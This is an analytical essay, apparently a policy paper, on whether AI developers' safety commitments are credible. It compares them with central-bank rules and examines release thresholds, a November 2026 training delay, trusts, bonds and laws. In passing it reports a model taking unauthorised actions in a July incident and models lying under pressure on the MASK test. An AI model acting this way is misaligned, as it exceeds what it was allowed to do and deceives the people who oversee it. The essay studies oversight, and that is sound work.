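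### A threshold that no longer required a pause

Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for AI research. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, so that two years of progress happen in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they improve ninefold, and a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

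Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is weaker evidence of this. The reason is coherent, and Anthropic may have changed the wording because it had learned more or because the earlier version was badly drafted. But the change made the threshold harder to reach while the company was approaching it.

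METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the research threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on its current models.

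Once meeting the threshold no longer meant a pause, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, even though no single model clearly had. This supports Karnofsky's argument about distorted assessments. The evidence is not conclusive, because two other things could explain the declaration. METR had just raised the question in public, and a company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus. The declaration also had less effect than under the old rule, because it called for better security, monitoring and outside review but did not automatically stop the next model.

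### The delay of November 2026

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had nevertheless decided to delay its next model. Press accounts differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describe a delay to training. Passages from Amodei's essay quoted in these and other articles show that Anthropic took several separate steps.

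| What Anthropic held back | What it did | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | Moved it from November to January | After at least six weeks, or later if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it, which pushed back some launches | When its classifiers for detecting misuse are good enough; no date given |
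| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Limited it during further testing | When testing and controls allowed; no date given |
| Research use of new frontier models to improve later ones | Introduced a waiting period as an experiment | 14 days after training, perhaps longer in future |

The six weeks therefore apply to pretraining, the first stage of training, and the pause in releases has no fixed length. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei says that the main purpose of the training delay was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident caused this delay, unlike an earlier pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased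 models for several weeks after two incidents in July, one of which involved a model taking unauthorised actions.

The new delay is good evidence for the defenders of discretion. No rule required it, since no developer had a clear lead: by Amodei's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a race. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Outsiders can see a transfer of that size more easily than a change to a private training schedule.

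It also raises the question of why Anthropic could pause alone in November if, as it said in February, pausing alone would only let less careful rivals set the pace. One answer is that a six-week delay sets a company back much less than a pause of unknown length, which the old policy might have required. Another is that OpenAI had also paused some of its training earlier in the year, so competition was less intense than Anthropic had feared. If the second answer is right, Anthropic gave up its promise before it needed to.

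Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic had not published its schedule beforehand, so there is no earlier date to measure the delay from. Another reader doubts that Amodei would fake a pause, because this would destroy trust for little gain, except perhaps in the last few months before AI surpasses people in everything.

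This matches Barro's model of reputation, in which people learn nothing from a weak policymaker's early good behaviour. A short delay while trust is still valuable is likewise weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it thought its next model would decide the race.

Anthropic's shares opened about 7 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45, according to ABC News. This does not fit the view that investors will always punish restraint. But the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and rumours had spread over the weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have been reacting to the rumours, or may have expected a six-week delay to make little difference to profits.

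Even if Anthropic's delay was sincere, it could not have all the effects of a kept promise, because people had not expected it, just as they had not expected the Federal Reserve's low interest rates after 2009. Legislators and rivals therefore could not take Anthropic's restraint into account before November, and they still don't know what will happen in January. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied, but has not said what would satisfy it.

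Time inconsistency does not explain the delay, because the company had not promised it and did not have to make it. Learning might explain it, since Amodei says Anthropic recently decided that its next models needed a higher standard. The company may also have wanted to win back trust. Nolan reports that several safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. It would help to tell these explanations apart if Anthropic published the standard before January, or if it extended the delay while a rival was releasing a stronger model.

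### xAI's limit on lying

Most developers' criteria depend on judgment, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a numerical limit. Its risk management framework of August 2025 required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. xAI later exempted a coding model from this limit.

Bad drafting explains part of this. A limit designed for a general assistant may not suit a tool that mainly writes software, and a better rule would have listed the kinds of model it covered. But xAI's limit was very lenient, and modest promises should be the easiest to keep, as they are in Barro and Gordon's model. The company still set the limit aside after a model failed to meet it.

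Time inconsistency is therefore also a plausible explanation, and an exemption based on a model's purpose can arise without competition. It would help to know whether xAI had planned to exempt coding models before it saw the result. Its later conduct is also evidence, because a company correcting a drafting mistake would write the exemption into its policy, define it narrowly and set another limit for coding models. A company that only wanted to release the model would wait and claim a new exemption the next time.

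### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added an exception for competition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

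OpenAI's provision is a state-contingent rule with an escape clause. It is better than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect, because it is triggered by a rival's release, which is public, whereas Anthropic's could be triggered by a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. Having to acknowledge the exception publicly also gives OpenAI a reason not to use it. The remaining conditions are weaker, because OpenAI decides for itself whether safeguards are comparable and whether the overall risk has increased. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their protections.

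Competition is the natural explanation for the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, and OpenAI stated that condition in advance. Having such an exception is not evidence of time inconsistency, because a consistent policy can respond to new circumstances. OpenAI's use of the exception would be better evidence. If competition were the true reason, the company would lower its safeguards only after a rival's release and restore them once the rival had improved its own. Keeping them lower after that would show that the rival's release was only an excuse.

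## Devices that could bind an AI developer

OpenAI wrote the exception to its own policy and decides when it applies. Most AI developers have the same control over their safety promises. A central bank faces firmer constraints, such as inflation figures that anyone can look up or a law that only a legislature can change. Most of these constraints have a counterpart in AI. How firmly each one binds depends on who can undo it, who can see a breach, what consequences a breach has, and what happens in a situation nobody foresaw.

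### Published reports and outside reviewers

Reputation can restrain a central bank because people can see how much inflation it produced. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is its own account of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the precautions it described, but generally in a later Risk Report, so outsiders may not learn of a departure until months afterwards.

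The published version can also be true but tell readers little. According to Zinner, the August 2026 report put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of 2, the level at which Anthropic's research threshold applies. METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that it was so close to the threshold.

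Reviewers such as METR can see more, but on terms that Anthropic sets. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much better access. This time METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important, and it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster, which is plausible but would also be a convenient reason for a company with something to hide.

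Anthropic's staff are better placed to notice a breach. Some of them see the complete report, any of them can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But many own shares, so they would lose money if a disclosure hurt the company.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed what it calls embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has since begun to admit them. They could shorten the time it takes to discover a breach more than any report could. But Anthropic invited them and can ask them to leave, and it would lose only trust if it broke any of these promises.

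### A trust and a safety committee

Rogoff's remedy was to give the decision to someone with different aims. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some power to people who are supposed to put safety ahead of profit. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 on terms that include the committee's powers.

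| Decision | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Cannot normally block it | Can halt it, even if the model meets OpenAI's own criteria |
| Training a model | Cannot normally block it | The published terms mention halting releases, not training |
| Choosing directors | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No power of its own, but the foundation appoints and removes directors |

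The trust has something close to a veto only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are just as dangerous. Both the board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report. Even then, the trust may be judging a model that people already use, because Anthropic does not have to publish a Risk Report before each release. In all other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

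In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to reject the company's choice of reviewer. Without such a demand, Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can therefore expose a bad decision more easily than it can prevent one. It cannot veto changes to the policy, because the board approves them and only has to consult the trust.

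To stop a release that the chief executive wanted, the trust would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That would take much longer than releasing a finished model. The threat of replacing directors could still deter a release if executives believed that the trustees would carry it out, much as the government's power to overrule the central bank influences the bank's decisions in Lohmann's model.

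It is hard to say how secure the trust is. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, its founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, whereas Federal Reserve governors serve fourteen-year terms so that they are hard to replace.

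OpenAI's committee has a clearer veto, and the company cannot quietly abolish it without breaking a commitment to two attorneys general. Outsiders know little about how the committee uses the veto. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay releases, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release.

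OpenAI's history suggests that legal powers can fail in practice. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. This is only indirect evidence, because the dispute was not about a release criterion. But a trust that tried to stop the release of a profitable model could meet the same resistance, especially from staff whose shares would lose value.

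Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects directors who choose to give up revenue but does little to make them do so, because under Delaware law only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors balance the two.

### Pay, bonds and liability

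Walsh's contract would cut a central banker's pay for every point of inflation. Several companies already tie pay to some form of safety. Microsoft, for example, has based part of its senior executives' pay on progress in cybersecurity since 2024. American stock exchanges also require listed companies to take back executives' bonuses if the accounts behind them turn out to be wrong. No leading AI developer appears to have published a contract that takes back bonuses from executives who break a release criterion or misreport a safety test, so this is still only a proposal. A board that sets such a penalty can also waive it, which was McCallum's objection to contracts for central bankers.

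A forfeitable bond is harder to waive. The company deposits money with a third party and loses the money if it breaks its promise. American law requires coal-mining companies to post such bonds to pay for restoring any land they abandon, but for AI developers the bonds are only an idea.

How large would a bond have to be? In the invented example of a developer with an unsafe model, breaking a believed promise gained it 4 without a rival and 12 with one. Let B be the size of the bond, p the chance of losing it after a breach, and f the chance of losing it by mistake after keeping the promise. The bond deters a breach if

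(p − f)B ≥ gain from the breach

A developer that keeps its promise still expects to lose fB. Its payoff would be −2 if it posted no bond and nobody believed it, so it gains from the bond only if its total payoff with the bond is higher than −2.

| Rival? | Chance of losing the bond after a breach | Chance of losing it by mistake | Smallest bond that works | Developer's total if it keeps the promise |
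|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 50% | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| No | 30% | 20% | 40 | −4 |
| Yes | 50% | 10% | 30 | −7 |

The bond in the first row solves the developer's problem. In the second row, the judge can barely tell a breach from an honest mistake, so the bond has to be so large that the risk of losing it unfairly outweighs the benefit of being believed. In the third row, the developer would refuse to post the bond unless its rival did too. Bonds would therefore work better for promises that are easy to check, such as leaving a model with outside testers for a set number of days, than for a promise that the model is safe.

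People injured by an AI product can already sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law, which no developer can repeal. Liability can also counter a temptation that comes from rivals. Suppose again that going ahead does 20 of expected harm to outsiders. If the developer had to pay for all of it, going ahead would cost it 22, while holding back would cost 14 even with a rival, so it would prefer to hold back even without a promise.

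But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the 20 is a one-in-a-thousand chance of 20,000 in damage, and the company is worth 5,000, it expects to pay only 5. Going ahead then costs it 7, which deters it if it has no rival but not if it has one. Victims of an epidemic would also struggle to prove that an AI model had helped to cause it. Compulsory insurance would cover more of the damage, though insurers have little experience in pricing such a risk.

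### Laws that hold companies to their own words

Three sets of rules now turn published safety policies into legal duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

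| Law | What a developer must do | Maximum penalty | May it rewrite its framework? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | In force since January 2026 |
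| RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours and answer to a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, on similar terms | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code and AI Act | Set criteria for acceptable risk, decide by them whether to proceed, and report to the EU's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but it must explain changes to the AI Office and still satisfy the Act | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

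The two state laws make it illegal to ignore a framework but not to weaken it. A developer in California could loosen a criterion on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since the company promises to publish any change by the day it takes effect. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

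The fines are also small. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The European maximum is about eleven days' revenue, a serious sum but less than a long delay to a major model might cost. Perhaps more important, the European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. A California court's finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would also hurt the company more than the fine.

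A developer can reduce its legal exposure by choosing which document to put its promises in. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. The law therefore applies most directly to that document, and the company can keep more ambitious plans in its voluntary policy. SB 53's ban on false statements still covers what the company says elsewhere about catastrophic risk.

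A law that holds companies only to their own written commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. The European code partly avoids this by requiring criteria for acceptable risk, but the company still proposes the criteria. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. This lets a company change its framework quickly, which helps in an unforeseen situation but also allows the change when the old framework has merely become expensive to keep.

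### Deception and securities law

Regulators can also use older laws to punish a company for misleading people. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and the outcome is unknown.

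An FTC case from 2004 came close to treating time inconsistency as an offence. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons for children, had promised not to share its customers' personal information. It later rented the information to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected to the company applying the new policy to people who had given their details under the old one. A company could still change its promise for future customers.

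The same principle would be hard to apply to release criteria, because the people who rely on them are mostly staff, and perhaps legislators, and consumer law does not protect them in those roles. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A similar order would bind an AI developer much more tightly than its own policy, because the company could not amend the order alone.

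Anthropic sold its first shares to the public on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Under securities law, buyers of those shares can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Zinner's comparison of successive drafts shows how carefully the company chose its words. In October it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration in its research only afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

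That admission was useful to everyone, but investors can recover only what they lost on their shares, and a company that breaks a safety promise may well become more valuable. Securities law therefore deters a developer from hiding risks to its business but does little to make it hold back a profitable model. It can even discourage promises, since a company that says little about its future conduct gives investors less to sue over.

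### Permission from the government

A developer that needs outside permission to release a model no longer makes the final decision. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An article in Lawfare in October 2026 called the result a licensing system in practice.

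Such a system can stop a release, and it lets officials respond to dangers that no rule covers. But discretionary permission is not a commitment to a rule, because nobody outside the government knows in advance what a model must do to pass. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have standards or follow them.

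The officials may also be time-inconsistent. A government might want developers to believe that it will block any model with weak safeguards, so that they invest in safeguards early. Once a valuable model is finished and foreign rivals are close behind, approving it may look better than blocking it. Developers that foresee this will invest less, as will those that think approval depends on something other than safety, such as their relations with the administration. Simons made a similar complaint about monetary authorities.

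An independent agency was the answer for interest rates, but the Supreme Court's Slaughter ruling makes that harder for AI, since a president can probably dismiss the heads of a new AI agency at will. A statute that set out the conditions for approval would give the agency's officials less room to change course, whoever appointed them.

Amodei proposed five principles for such a statute in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how they would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

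- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
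- Capability thresholds would block training or release unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the closest of the five to a simple rule, because anyone can check compliance by counting days. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself, but Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The last principle would be the most powerful, but officials would have to decide what counts as a matching improvement. Unless the law defined this, they would have about as much discretion as they do now.

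Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and thinks obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points and calls liability vital but insufficient. As of early December, the principles were only an outline for a bill. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework in January on the pace of development.

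In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. A leading company may welcome a limit on the pace of development because it makes it harder for rivals to catch up. This is a good reason for others to write the details of the limit, but not a reason to go without a law, since that would leave the decision to the companies.

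### When rivals are the problem

No device that a company adopts alone can stop a rival from taking its customers. In the example with a rival, a developer that binds itself more tightly ends up worse off unless the rival also holds back.

An AI developer could bind itself with conditional promises. Anthropic has made two conditional promises to delay. It also says it will make a significant effort to match any competitor's precaution that is clearly better than its own and no more burdensome to adopt, but it does not promise to delay while it catches up. The promise to match competitors may spread easy improvements through the industry, but it won't stop a race, because the precautions that matter most in a race are burdensome.

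A conditional promise also works only if each company can see what the other does. Suppose two developers each get 4 per round while both hold back, and one can get 8 per round by cheating. Once the cheating is discovered, both get −2 per round forever. If the victim notices after one round, a discount factor of 0.4 is enough to prevent cheating. If the victim takes two rounds to notice, the cheat collects the extra 4 twice, and the discount factor must be at least 0.63. Companies train their best models in secret, so such delays are likely. Embedded evaluators could shorten them if they worked at every company and could tell each one whether the others were keeping their promises.

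Companies that agree among themselves to delay products may also break competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to supply less. A law that sets the same rule for every developer avoids this risk and also covers companies that would never have joined an agreement. Anthropic concludes in its policy that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry.

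A national law does not bind foreign developers, so Amodei proposed in his September essay that the US coordinate with China on safety while continuing to limit exports. An agreement between governments faces the same difficulties as a promise between companies, because no court above them can enforce it. But it could begin with a narrow commitment, such as a shared waiting period before release, which would be easier to monitor than a shared definition of safety.

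### Designing a release criterion

Athey and colleagues' result on capped discretion suggests mixing strict and flexible terms. A developer knows things about its models that outsiders do not, so it should have some freedom to act on that knowledge, but only within a limit that outsiders can check. Nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, but it is easier to check how long an outside evaluator had access to it, whether the evaluator objected, and when the public could first use it.

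A criterion might therefore prohibit general release until an independent evaluator has had full access for 30 days and has published its main conclusions. The developer could wait longer, but it could not release the model earlier on the strength of its own test results, because outsiders cannot verify them. The requirement would sometimes delay a harmless model, just as a cap on inflation sometimes prevents useful surprise inflation.

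The criterion also needs an escape clause for emergencies, such as an epidemic already under way that a model could help stop. Lohmann showed that using such a clause should carry a penalty large enough to discourage its use in ordinary times. Suppose that an early release in a real emergency is worth 15 to the developer. Without a rival, the temptation to release early in ordinary times is 4, so any penalty between 4 and 15 will work. A rival raises that temptation to 12, so the penalty must lie between 12 and 15. If nobody can estimate these figures closely, a company under competitive pressure will either use the clause every year or fail to use it when it should. A common rule for all developers also helps here, because it lowers the temptation in ordinary times.

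The cost could be a payment, or giving up the revenue from the early weeks. Public embarrassment alone is probably too weak, because a company can always describe its situation as an emergency. Someone other than the developer should also decide whether the clause applies. This would reduce the pressure on the company's own staff to reach a convenient conclusion. Karnofsky objected to strict rules because of that pressure.

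### The danger of binding too early

The best objection to these devices is that a firm commitment preserves mistakes. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason for stronger protections. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not require them. If a law had fixed the 2023 threshold, developers might have spent years guarding against the wrong danger. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in the state laws could also become outdated, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

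Friedman's money growth rule had a similar weakness, because it relied on a forecast of velocity that turned out to be wrong. Central banks had decades of data when they adopted inflation targets, whereas developers have only a few years' experience with release criteria. But waiting for more experience is also dangerous, because it could allow an epidemic, which can't be reversed the way a bad rule usually can. A developer will also find it harder to accept a limit once it has a valuable model that the limit would restrict.

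With a delay, a developer may be able to correct mistakes in a release criterion without being able to weaken it for a model it has already built. Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic rules should take effect only after two years. A developer, or a law, could likewise allow changes to a release criterion at any time but apply a weaker version only to models whose training begins after the change. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under such a provision, the original standard would have applied to that model.

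The provision would sometimes hold back a safe model because of a rule that everyone now thinks is wrong, and the escape clause would have to cover those cases. The provision would also have to define clearly when training begins, because developers often build a new model by continuing to train an old one, and a company that wanted the weaker rule would have a reason to call the result new.
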